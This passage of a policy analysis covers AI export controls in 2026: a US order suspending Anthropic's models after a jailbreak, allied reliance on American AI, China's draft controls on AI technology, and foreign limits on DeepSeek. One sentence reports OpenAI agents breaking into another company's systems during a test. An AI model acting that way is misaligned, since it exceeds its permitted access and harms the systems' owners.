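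The order was also indiscriminate. The law depended on citizenship and residency, but an online service mostly has only its customers' payment details and approximate locations. Anthropic had been checking some users' identities since April, but it could not check hundreds of millions of people in an evening. The order therefore cut off American hospitals and allied governments as well as any Chinese spies. Axios reports that losing the models weakened allies' cyber defences.

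The rules on employees created a different problem because, as Rozenshtein points out, a control on foreign staff might exclude the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that such a ban locks most of the leading laboratories' engineers out of their own models, since up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the rules don't treat as foreign persons. But even a much smaller share could include people essential to a project.

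The exemption of 26 June avoided the nationality problem by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees. This allowed Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, to return before Fable 5, because its users were few and known and the government could approve them by name. That method does not work for a product on general sale.

### The case for such a power and the case against

Hoefer distinguishes two ways to decide when a model needs control. Under an incremental-risk approach, the government asks whether the model lets adversaries do more than they already could with other tools. Under a capability-based approach, a dangerous ability is enough to justify control, even if other tools provide the same ability.

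Anthropic argued that the jailbreak added little risk, and its tests, though limited, support this. It warned that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the same standard would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can make a model completely resistant. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter to Lutnick. They had professional reasons to want the models back, but they were well placed to judge how unusual the reported flaws were.

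The capability-based argument is stronger than the weak evidence about this jailbreak might suggest. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model behind a set of safeguards, so a serious failure of those safeguards could give anyone that ability. Officials who wait for proof of harm may act too late, since nobody can take back a stolen database or an exploit already circulating. A temporary order also does much less harm than a permanent one if it turns out to be mistaken. Hoefer adds, less flatteringly, that governments may prefer this approach because it is easier to administer. Judging incremental risk requires up-to-date knowledge of what every other model can do.

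These arguments support having some emergency power to stop a model, but not the way the department used it. Lutnick published no criteria, and Anthropic could not see the evidence against it. Because of the president's dispute with the company, outsiders could not rule out favouritism. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called that month for a government power to block dangerous models, based on outside assessment and with protection against arbitrary decisions. Members of Congress from both parties also questioned how BIS was using its powers.

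Froman compares the models to China's magnets, as a chokepoint that a government can open or close at will. Each use of this power shows foreign customers the danger of relying on American AI, which also undermines Washington's foreign policy aim of getting allies to build on American technology.

In return, Anthropic promised officials in the settlement expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and misuse, and its reports on malicious users before publication. It also offered computing power for government research. Anthropic already keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the government closed a chokepoint and gained a better panopticon. It gained this leverage directly over an American company, and over foreign users only through that company.

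### Review before release

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, President Trump signed a gentler executive order on advanced AI. It directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Developers and officials would also choose "trusted partners" to get the models early. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the order disclaims any licensing requirement and sets a 1 August deadline for the framework.

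After the June letter, developers deciding whether to cooperate voluntarily with the government knew that it could restrict their models. On the day that Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI described this as a short-term step taken at the government's request. According to Axios, it also said that such reviews were not sustainable. When a congressman asked Kessler in July how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

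The arrangement gives officials much of the influence of a licensing system without its safeguards. A developer that skips the review risks a letter like the one Anthropic received, but no public standard specifies which test results would lead to one. Hoefer observes that CAISI already evaluates leading models before release, but no rule connects its findings to consequences. The threat also depends on doubtful law. It works while developers prefer negotiation to a lawsuit, but a court ruling that model access is not an export would greatly weaken it.

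Congress could give the power a firmer legal basis. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). A statute could let the government shut down a dangerous model regardless of who was using it, which is how the June order worked in practice. The government would then not have to treat every conversation with a foreigner as an export.

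## Allied states that depend on US models

Anthropic could negotiate with the Commerce Department in June 2026, but its foreign customers could only wait. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Many governments had worried for years about relying on American technology, and this loss of access gave them an example of the risk.

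### Why a service is a riskier thing to depend on

A country that imports American chips also depends on the United States, but it has time to adjust if the supply is cut off. The chips already in its data centres keep working, and it falls behind only over several years. A customer cut off from a model loses the use of it immediately and keeps only the answers it has already received. Woodward and Rogoyski describe this as a shift "from controlling things to controlling relationships".

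Having several contracts doesn't necessarily protect a buyer from losing access. Companies that bought Anthropic's models through the large cloud platforms lost them when direct customers did, because the licence requirement applied to Anthropic. They usually had no claim for compensation either, since Anthropic was obeying the law.

A government can also restore a service to one customer at a time, as the Commerce Department did with its list of approved organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski expect this to become a diplomatic tool, with continued access depending on a country's security commitments or on how much it works with Chinese technology companies. An allied government could lose its best defensive tool while its attackers keep using open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

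### Few places to turn

The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for leading AI systems and produce all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models (large general-purpose models), according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A Dutch company that replaced Fable 5 with an OpenAI model in June would still have depended on the US government.

Most countries can't easily run large models themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors that AI needs. The United States and China together had 49 cloud regions with such processors, and the rest of the world had 52. This count overstates the rest of the world's position because it includes every site equally, regardless of its size or owner.

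The European Union gets about 70% of its cloud computing from companies based outside it, according to Nolan. Its best-known model developer is the French company Mistral, whose models trail the American ones. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France*, notes that critics in other EU countries consider one national champion a weak basis for European sovereignty.

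### What governments said and what they paid for

The European Commission said within two days that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026).

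At the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a lunch for the group's leaders, including President Trump, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. TechCrunch's *World leaders want American AI* (2026) reports Macron's warning that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, this could harm European customers' economies and the AI companies themselves. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, raised a similar concern.

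The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" mechanism to get around the block, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). Despite the talk of independence, they were asking for more reliable access to American models.

France made the clearest new funding commitment that week. Jucan (2026), in *Franța face o nouă mutare în „războiul AI”*, reports that the government promised another €655 million for AI and said it would end a contract with Palantir, an American data-analysis company. *Trump's AI Kill Switch Rankles G7 Summit* describes German agencies leaving Palantir too. These decisions fit the mood at the time, but the order probably didn't prompt them, since Palantir sells software and a government is unlikely to plan such a change in four days. The €655 million (about $760 million) is small for this industry. Woodward and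 Rogoyski put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre near $40 billion.

Most of the larger plans came before the order. On 3 June the European Commission proposed a technology package with an estimated €422 billion of investment over ten years, but it hasn't confirmed who would pay. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra, quoted by Nolan, called the package "very feeble". Also in June, before the order, Canada announced its plan to help middle powers build an alternative, according to Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). In April, Britain launched a £500 million programme to invest in domestic AI companies.

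The order therefore strengthened the case for spending that governments already wanted, but it probably did little more. France's AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said in RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026) that the suspension would help Europe reduce its dependence.

### Ways to insure against a cut-off

Woodward and Rogoyski advise most states not to try to train leading models. The cost of a final training run has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and on recent trends will pass $1 billion by 2027. That excludes the know-how of the leading laboratories, which money alone doesn't buy. They recommend a combination of cheaper measures, and most of the costs here are their rough estimates:

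| Option | What it protects against | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access guarantees | A sudden or arbitrary cut-off | Political concessions | The US government could break them |
| Running models at home | Loss of a foreign service, and foreign access to sensitive data | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Usually needs American chips |
| Open-weight models | Withdrawal of a model already downloaded | Free to download, under $10 million to adapt | Weaker than the best closed models |
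| Pooled regional capacity | Being too small to afford enough computing alone | $3–5 billion per 100,000 chips, shared | Members must agree on who uses it |

**Access guarantees** are the only one of these options that would keep the best American models available. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access fails, much as they do for energy and defence supplies. A promise alone would have given allies little protection on 12 June. It would be more credible if the ally had something to withhold in return, as does the Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML. Allies may also have to make large concessions. The United Arab Emirates obtained American support for a five-gigawatt AI campus by accepting US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

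Spending can't replace these negotiations. Britain's public AI computing capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second) within a year of its January 2025 action plan. But its Isambard-AI supercomputer uses only about 5 megawatts, compared with 130 to 180 for a leading training cluster. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic.

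**Running models domestically** is cheaper than the sums in national AI strategies suggest. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so the hardware for one copy of the model costs roughly $2–3 million. With $100 million, a government could buy hardware for 30 to 50 copies, not counting electricity and staff. That could serve sensitive government work and critical infrastructure, though not a whole economy.

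The *Sovereign AI Index* from CNAS, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, concludes that national data centres mostly move a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. About 70% of the projects it tracks have a foreign partner, usually an American one. I think the conclusion understates the value of these data centres. A ministry that moves from an American cloud service to its own American chips still depends on the United States, but a cut-off would then take years, rather than an evening, to do its full damage.

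**Open-weight models** can run on that hardware. The best ones trail closed models by about three months on general tests and six or seven months on cybersecurity, so a tax office would lose little by switching to one, but a cyber defence agency would lose more. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor quoted by Nolan, questions whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race. She recommends smaller models that need less computing.

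Political decisions could also restrict the supply of open models. In July 2026, after reports that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement defending open models. A group of 179 start-up founders and companies had already written to the administration. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and regularly practise switching to them. A government that rents an open-weight model from a foreign cloud provider could still lose access to it.

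They also suggest that organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, which in practice means one American and one Chinese. A NATO defence ministry would be unlikely to send its data to a company in Beijing, but it might run a downloaded Chinese model on isolated machines. The US government has adopted part of this advice. In a June memorandum, the president told national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems.

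**Pooled regional capacity** lets small countries share computing power that none could buy alone. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. Together they would have fewer than the 550,000 at Colossus 2, a single data centre run by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Industrial electricity also costs about twice as much in Europe as in America. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants to extend the pool to Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. That would help with the cost, but every member would want to use the machines at the same time in a crisis.

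### Selling the whole package

The US government was trying to sell more American AI abroad while other governments looked for ways to depend less on it. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies propose complete packages, from chips and data centres to models, security and applications, and the government supports the proposals it selects with finance and diplomacy. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) quotes the administration's broader aim to "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world".

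Packages suit a buyer that lacks the staff to assemble a system itself. They could also give the United States influence at several levels, because it could cut off access to the model immediately and the supply of new chips more slowly. The programme's other purpose is to win these customers before Chinese companies do.

The results Kerry mentions are diplomatic. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, offered to help other countries achieve "strategic autonomy" with American technology. Kerry also says 24 governments support the declaration for Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains that India joined that month. These agreements may lead to sales, but they aren't evidence that foreign governments are buying the packages. The Emirati campus is closer to what the programme is meant to produce, although the US and the UAE agreed on it in May 2025, before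 the programme existed.

Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary in 2013, thinks the June order "set fire" to this strategy, because a package is much less attractive if Washington may withhold its most advanced models from all foreigners. Buyers could still accept the chips and the data centre but run an open-weight model on them, to avoid relying on model access that could be cut off overnight.

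### Does using leverage destroy it?

The argument that selling AI services gives the United States power depends on buyers lacking alternatives. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country, including China, was close enough in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider. On this view, foreign governments will object but continue to buy US services.

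Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School gives the opposite view in Nolan's article. He says unilateral control might increase American leverage at first, but allies could respond by reducing their dependence. The research firm Gartner was already warning companies to treat government intervention as an operational risk. Even a company that Washington would never target has a reason to prepare a second supplier, since it can't know what the next order will cover.

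Kerry compares the order to Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance of internet traffic. The Obama administration added to the alarm abroad by reassuring Americans that the programme didn't apply to them. European customers looked for local data centres and providers, and the EU's highest court later struck down two successive agreements on sending personal data to the United States.

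That history supports both sides. Distrust after Snowden's revelations lasted for more than a decade and led to a great deal of new law, yet Europeans still buy most of their cloud computing abroad, largely from American companies. But the surveillance he revealed didn't interrupt anyone's work, and a finance director can more easily estimate the cost of an interruption than of surveillance.

### GPS and Galileo

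Satellite navigation is a closer precedent. The United States built GPS for its military and let civilians use it free, but for years it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of losing the signal was enough to make others build their own systems. Europe financed Galileo, China developed BeiDou and Russia restored its older GLONASS network, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

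American assurances about GPS came too late, or carried too little weight, to stop European allies from building their own system. European governments approved Galileo's development in 2002, two years after the United States had improved the free GPS signal. In 2007 Washington announced that its next generation of satellites wouldn't be able to degrade that signal. Europe continued with Galileo, which began its first services in December 2016.

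Europeans still use GPS, but most new phones also use Europe's Galileo system, and if one fails the other still works. The United States has therefore lost much of its power over GPS users. Something similar could happen with AI if foreign companies keep paying for American models but have tested replacements ready. Sales figures would then be a poor measure of how much leverage the United States still had.

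In some ways, AI customers have more reason to worry than GPS users did. The United States cut Europe off from Fable 5, which it never did with GPS. Woodward and Rogoyski add that assurances are less credible when private companies own the technology, because those companies also answer to shareholders and creditors.

The comparison with Galileo fails mainly on cost. Galileo had a fixed target, and once its satellites were in orbit, Europe had a system about as useful as GPS. A state that matched the best AI model would have to do it again the next year. If a training run costs $1 billion in 2027 and costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year, a run in 2030 would cost about $14 billion. The growth may well slow, but a project that takes as long as Galileo did would still be trying to match a model many generations old.

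Partial independence is worth much more in AI than in satellite navigation, because last year's model can still do most office work, while a quarter of a satellite constellation is of little use. It also gets cheaper quickly. Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to an estimate Woodward and Rogoyski cite. At that rate, the computing needed falls 23-fold in three years, so matching a model that cost $50 million to train in 2023 would cost about $2 million in 2026. Europe waited 14 years for Galileo, but anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model today.

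The US can also deny access to AI more selectively than access to GPS. GPS satellites broadcast to everyone below them without a list of users, so denying the signal to one customer is impractical, but AI providers can close individual accounts. Washington could offer Japan a firm guarantee of access and Brazil none, which would weaken the common interest that held Galileo's members together. Unlike the military operators of GPS, which is free to use, American AI companies need foreign revenue and will lobby against cut-offs.

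The precedent suggests that allied states probably won't build rivals to the best American models, but will buy enough fallback capacity to make a sudden cut-off less frightening. The United States would keep an advantage in the most demanding work, especially cyber defence, but lose most of its leverage over routine uses.

### Whether China gains

*Fable of the Mythos Saga*, published by the Peterson Institute for International Economics in July 2026, argues that ad hoc American controls on AI models could help China. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on it when they warn that unexplained letters create the most uncertainty and push users towards rival suppliers. A published rule can be just as strict, but customers can read it and see whether it affects them. A private letter with no criteria gives every foreign customer some reason to look elsewhere, and the strongest models outside American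 control are Chinese.

James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, also expects customers who leave American suppliers to turn to China, because he thinks they "won't turn to Europe". Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes a similar prediction and adds that open models are often cheaper and easier to adapt to non-Western countries' needs. Neither gives figures for customers who switched after the order. Leicht is more cautious, describing Chinese models as an attractive back-up for some applications.

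Keeping a Chinese model as a back-up might be enough to weaken American leverage, but China gains less from this than it would if customers simply moved to Chinese providers. A bank in Jakarta that downloads a Chinese model doesn't pay the developer or need an account, and it probably runs the model on Nvidia chips. China gains influence over the tools that engineers learn and build on, and may later gain customers for paid services. It doesn't gain the power to cut off access that Washington used in June, because a Chinese developer can't switch off a downloaded model, though it could stop publishing the weights of its next one.

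## China's controls on AI technology, staff and services

Chinese developers may soon need the government's permission to publish the weights of their most capable models. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and from the same day they required companies to register some transfers abroad. The controls do not cover selling foreigners access to the same models over a network. The ministries based their policy on this distinction between exporting a model and selling access to it. In the United States, BIS had made a similar distinction in letters to individual companies, but departed from it in the June order on Anthropic.

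### What the draft covers

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it controls. Hogan Lovells' *2024-2025 Global AI Trends Guide* explains that exporters need a licence for restricted technologies, may not export prohibited ones, and can export any others freely once they have filed the contract. China added AI to the catalogue on 28 August 2020, three weeks after President Trump issued an executive order targeting TikTok, according to Clifford Chance's *The legal landscape for artificial intelligence in mainland China*. The ministry responded to the order by using the catalogue as a bargaining tool, well before the latest draft. It restricted technology for personalised recommendations, so TikTok's owner, ByteDance, would need Beijing's approval to sell the app with its algorithm.

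*Announcement No. 48* (商务部、科技部, 2026), from China's commerce and science ministries, proposes 40 additions to the country's export controls, of which 23 concern AI and the rest solar power and biomedicine. It would prohibit 14 of these exports and restrict the other 26. The prohibited AI technologies would include software that generates and mutates malicious code, models trained on "core data" (the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law), and high-performance agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work.

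The restricted list matters more to ordinary developers. According to Rong (2026) in the Chinese magazine Southern Window, it would require a licence for the technology behind a large model if the model used at least 10^26 operations of training compute, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten.

The first threshold is the same as in the abandoned US control on weights, but few Chinese models are likely to reach it. By DeepSeek's published figures, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The parameter threshold is easier to cross because it includes all of a model's parameters, even if the model uses only a small share of them for each token. Rong identifies Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as having more than 2 trillion parameters. Z.AI's delayed GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion, would also exceed that number.

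The top-ten condition is the vaguest. The draft doesn't name the rankings, which may concern performance, use or efficiency, according to a Reuters report relayed by EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). A developer can count its model's parameters before release but can't know where the model will rank. If rankings by use count, a model could become restricted because it is popular with foreign users.

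The draft restricts technology for agents that can break a job into a chain of at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in dividing the job and 90% success on the steps. It also covers agents that can use 200 or more outside tools and choose the right one at least 90% of the time. Techniques for running clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips are restricted too, so a Chinese company that built a data centre of that size for a customer in the Middle East would need a licence for the technology it handed over.

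Chip designs are on the restricted list as well, but finished chips aren't. China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) told reporters that the controls don't cover products made with the listed AI technologies. The US chip controls, by contrast, began with finished processors. This difference fits the two countries' positions, since Washington wants to deny China hardware it can't yet make in quantity, while Beijing would like foreigners to buy Chinese hardware without learning to make it.

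The ministry says it aims to prevent misuse and loss of control, and denies targeting any country. This aim explains the ban on exporting malicious-code generators better than it explains the licence requirement for agents that handle 200 tools. Chinese analysts quoted in the state-owned Global Times article *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) were more direct about the economic aim, saying that China used to import most of its technology but now exports it too, so it needs to stop core technologies from flowing out.

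### Why selling access is left out

The commerce ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it. When a customer in Nairobi sends questions to a server in Hangzhou, only answers leave. BIS used almost the same reasoning about software on American servers in 2014. Applied to a restricted model, the test gives these results:

| What reaches the foreign customer | Treatment under the draft |
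|---|---|
| Answers through an API, website, app or online software | Outside the controls |
| A light version running on the customer's own device | Outside the controls |
| Weights that were already public | Outside the controls |
| Newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| A model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| A model installed on other servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

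Beijing also has a commercial reason for this. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that Beijing prefers to keep intellectual property and research in China while selling access and operations abroad. This lets foreign revenue grow while the weights of closed models, the training methods and the engineers stay within reach of Chinese law.

Officials had considered much stricter controls. Since June 2026 they had been discussing options that ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The October draft is near the lighter end of that range. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting overseas access to the best models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid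 US rivalry* (2026). The earlier talks are known only from unnamed sources, but they suggest that officials chose to leave services out and could revisit that choice.

The exclusion also leaves distillation unrestricted. The same ministry had complained in July that American companies were distilling Chinese models, yet it would let anyone abroad keep buying the models' outputs. This makes sense if the ministry doesn't consider distillation much of a loss. Limiting API access would also protect very little for models whose weights are public.

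Researchers at leading Chinese laboratories have asked whether the rules cover training or running a model on foreign-owned servers abroad, according to Reuters, which cited one person briefed on the matter. Chinese developers had used such servers in Malaysia and Indonesia to get access to American chips. If the rules do apply, a developer might need permission from Beijing to put a restricted closed model on rented machines in Johor, and the data centre might need a licence from Washington to rent them out.

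The ministry's test is hard to apply when a company trains a model abroad. If the training happens in Malaysia, the finished weights are created there and never cross the Chinese border. The training code and methods usually do, so officials could treat those as the export, but the published explanation doesn't make clear whether they count.

### Publishing weights

The draft excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Rong expects it to have little practical effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro, even though the model has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten, because anyone can download its weights. The exclusion does not cover ERNIE 5.0 because Baidu has kept it closed.

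A new release is different because it isn't public until the developer publishes it. The ministry would treat publication as an export and give it an automatic licence, which it describes as approval almost as soon as the developer reports. The licence may be a formality for now, but officials would learn of a release beforehand and could withhold the licence if they later decided that automatic approval was a mistake. They would have to act before publication, because a government can't stop a model from spreading after that.

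Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or lets a foreign party become its owner or controller. This also applies to deals already under way. The company has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list, then report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price.

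Registration doesn't amount to approval, and the requirement doesn't seem to have stopped open releases. An account linked to China's state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to publish models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the registration requirement began. The public comment period closed on 15 November.

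The ministry also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed in 2025, if they need the technology for joint training and shared rules. This gives China a milder form of leverage, because it can reward joining with quicker licences.

### The Manus case

China's government had already gone to great lengths to keep an AI company out of American ownership. Manus, an agent developed in China, drew wide attention in the spring of 2025. That summer the company behind it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2–2.5 billion.

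Several Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement and was an independent company again. Rong cites critics at Fudan University who compared this kind of move abroad to taking a bath, in which the company washes off its Chinese origin before a sale.

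Beijing was able to block the deal even though the seller was formally a Singapore company and the buyer was American. Officials had a legal argument because the technology came from China. They may also have put pressure on the founders personally. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that officials had barred two of them from leaving the country during the review. The prohibition of the deal and its outcome are public, but the report of the travel ban relies on the newspaper's sources.

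It is also unclear how much China recovered. Meta announced the purchase eight months before the deal ended. If Meta's engineers studied Manus's code or worked with its staff in that time, they kept what they learned after the purchase was cancelled. The main effect is probably on future founders, who now know that moving to Singapore may not make a sale possible.

The government has since turned this intervention into general rules. New regulations on outbound investment took effect on 1 July, and the October registration duty expressly covers a change of control to a foreign owner. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes the ministry consulting companies about how to stop Western buyers from acquiring leading start-ups. This could backfire, because a founder who expects to sell to an American company now has a reason to start the company abroad,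 before there is any Chinese technology to export.

### Keeping people in the country

There is less evidence of limits on ordinary AI staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. In March 2025, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. No published rule sets travel limits for AI researchers as a group. But Chinese law lets the government stop a citizen from leaving if it thinks the departure could harm national security or interests, so the government could impose such limits without announcing them.

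American deemed export rules limit what a company may disclose to foreigners, but they don't stop an American engineer from taking a job in Beijing. China's reported measures instead restrict its own citizens' travel abroad. An engineer who can't leave China can't explain a training method in person to people in other countries, whether or not the method is on a control list.

The two approaches suit a country that attracts researchers and a country that produces them. The think tank MacroPolo looked at authors of papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and picked out roughly the top fifth:

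| Share of top-tier AI researchers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree there (2022) | 47% | 18% |
| Worked there in 2019 | 11% | 59% |
| Worked there in 2022 | 28% | 42% |

At least two-fifths of the researchers with Chinese first degrees were working elsewhere in 2022, even if all of the 28% who worked in China had also studied there. But China's share of the jobs had more than doubled in three years. These figures come from one conference, which is an imperfect sample and leaves out engineers who don't publish.

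Leading researchers of Chinese origin who have settled in America mostly stay. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 who were at US institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were in 2025. The growth in the number of researchers in China therefore seems to come largely from people who never left. A Hoover Institution study of about 200 DeepSeek paper authors found that more than half had done all their study and work in China, and about a quarter had spent some time at an American institution.

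These figures weaken the case for talent controls in both countries. American deemed export rules don't apply to a researcher who trained in Hangzhou and stayed there, or to one who has become a US permanent resident. Travel limits may help Beijing keep the people it has, but they could discourage some of the experienced researchers it most wants back from returning, since China might not let them leave again.

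### How much foreigners use Chinese models

Chinese developers sell access to their models abroad and also give many of the weights away. Public usage figures mostly combine the two. OpenRouter, an American marketplace where programmers can switch between models, published a study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in December 2025. Chinese open-weight models rose from about 1% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged 13% over the year. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to try new models, so these models' share in the wider economy was surely lower. Many customers also used the Chinese models through an American host, in which case the Chinese developer did not earn the fee or see the request.

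Chinese developers accounted for 17% of model downloads in the year to August 2025 and American developers for just under 16%, according to researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A download may be used for a student's experiment or a national project. In November 2025, for example, Singapore's government-backed AI programme built a new version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen, after basing earlier versions on American models.

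Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek's highest market shares in the second half of 2025 were 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. American companies don't sell their models in some of these places, so the high shares partly reflect a lack of competition. All these figures predate the strongest Chinese models of 2026. AsiaOne reports that Chinese models have continued to gain ground abroad because they are cheap and improving.

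### What Beijing could do with this

In principle, China's government could order a Chinese API provider to cut off a country or hand over records of customers' queries. DeepSeek's privacy policy states that it stores users' data in China, where the law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. There is no public case of Beijing cutting foreign customers off from an AI model as Washington did in June.

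If China ordered its developers to cut off foreign customers, open weights would weaken the effect. A customer who lost access to DeepSeek's own service could get the same model within a day from a host in the United States or Germany. An order like the one against Anthropic would therefore work well only for models that China's developers keep closed. It would also do the most harm in countries such as Belarus and Russia, which have few other suppliers and which Beijing has little desire to punish.

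With open-weight models, Beijing's leverage comes from being able to withhold the next version, and the draft would give it a convenient legal means to do so. That leverage is real but modest. Users would keep the models they had and fall behind only over months, and they could switch to another open model or pay an American provider.

The developer also decides what is in the weights. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 produced code with serious security flaws 19% of the time when the request had no political context, and 27% of the time when it mentioned that the customer was based in Tibet. CrowdStrike didn't claim that DeepSeek had intended this, and a side effect of training the model to follow political rules seems more likely. Even if unintended, this kind of influence is present in every copy of the weights, and the user has no provider's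 log to check. Unlike with a service, though, anyone who suspects a problem can test and retrain the weights.

### How other governments limit Chinese services

Most foreign restrictions so far have targeted DeepSeek's app and API, and they began within weeks of R1's release. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Taiwan barred government agencies from using the service, and Australia banned it from government devices in early February. In the United States, the Navy, NASA and several states, including Texas, adopted their own bans.

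South Korea's restrictions on DeepSeek went beyond official devices. In February 2025, its privacy regulator got the company to suspend new downloads of its app. The regulator also found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without their consent. Downloads resumed in late April after DeepSeek changed its practices. The regulator had used access to the South Korean market to change how a Chinese provider handled data, which a ban on government phones would not have done.

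The Czech Republic's restrictions on DeepSeek were the most carefully drawn. In July 2025 its cyber security agency told public bodies not to use the company's products, including the API, but exempted open models that they run locally without contacting the company's servers. The exemption fits the main worry, that the Chinese state might see users' data. It doesn't address flaws in the weights, so an agency that relies on it still has to test the model.

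Governments that also want to exclude Chinese model weights face a harder task, because a buyer may not know that a product uses them. In March 2026 the American company Cursor acknowledged, after users noticed, that it had built its new coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A procurement ban on Moonshot's own services would not have covered Composer 2. To exclude Chinese models altogether, an agency would have to make every software supplier disclose the base models it used, and would have little way to check the answers.

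## European Union rules for AI services from abroad

South Korea's privacy regulator could make DeepSeek change how it handled data because DeepSeek wanted Korean users. The European Union has the same kind of leverage because its market has about 450 million people. European companies make few of the leading models and control little of the world's AI compute, but any company that wants to sell AI in the EU has to follow the EU's AI Act.

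### When the Act binds a foreign company

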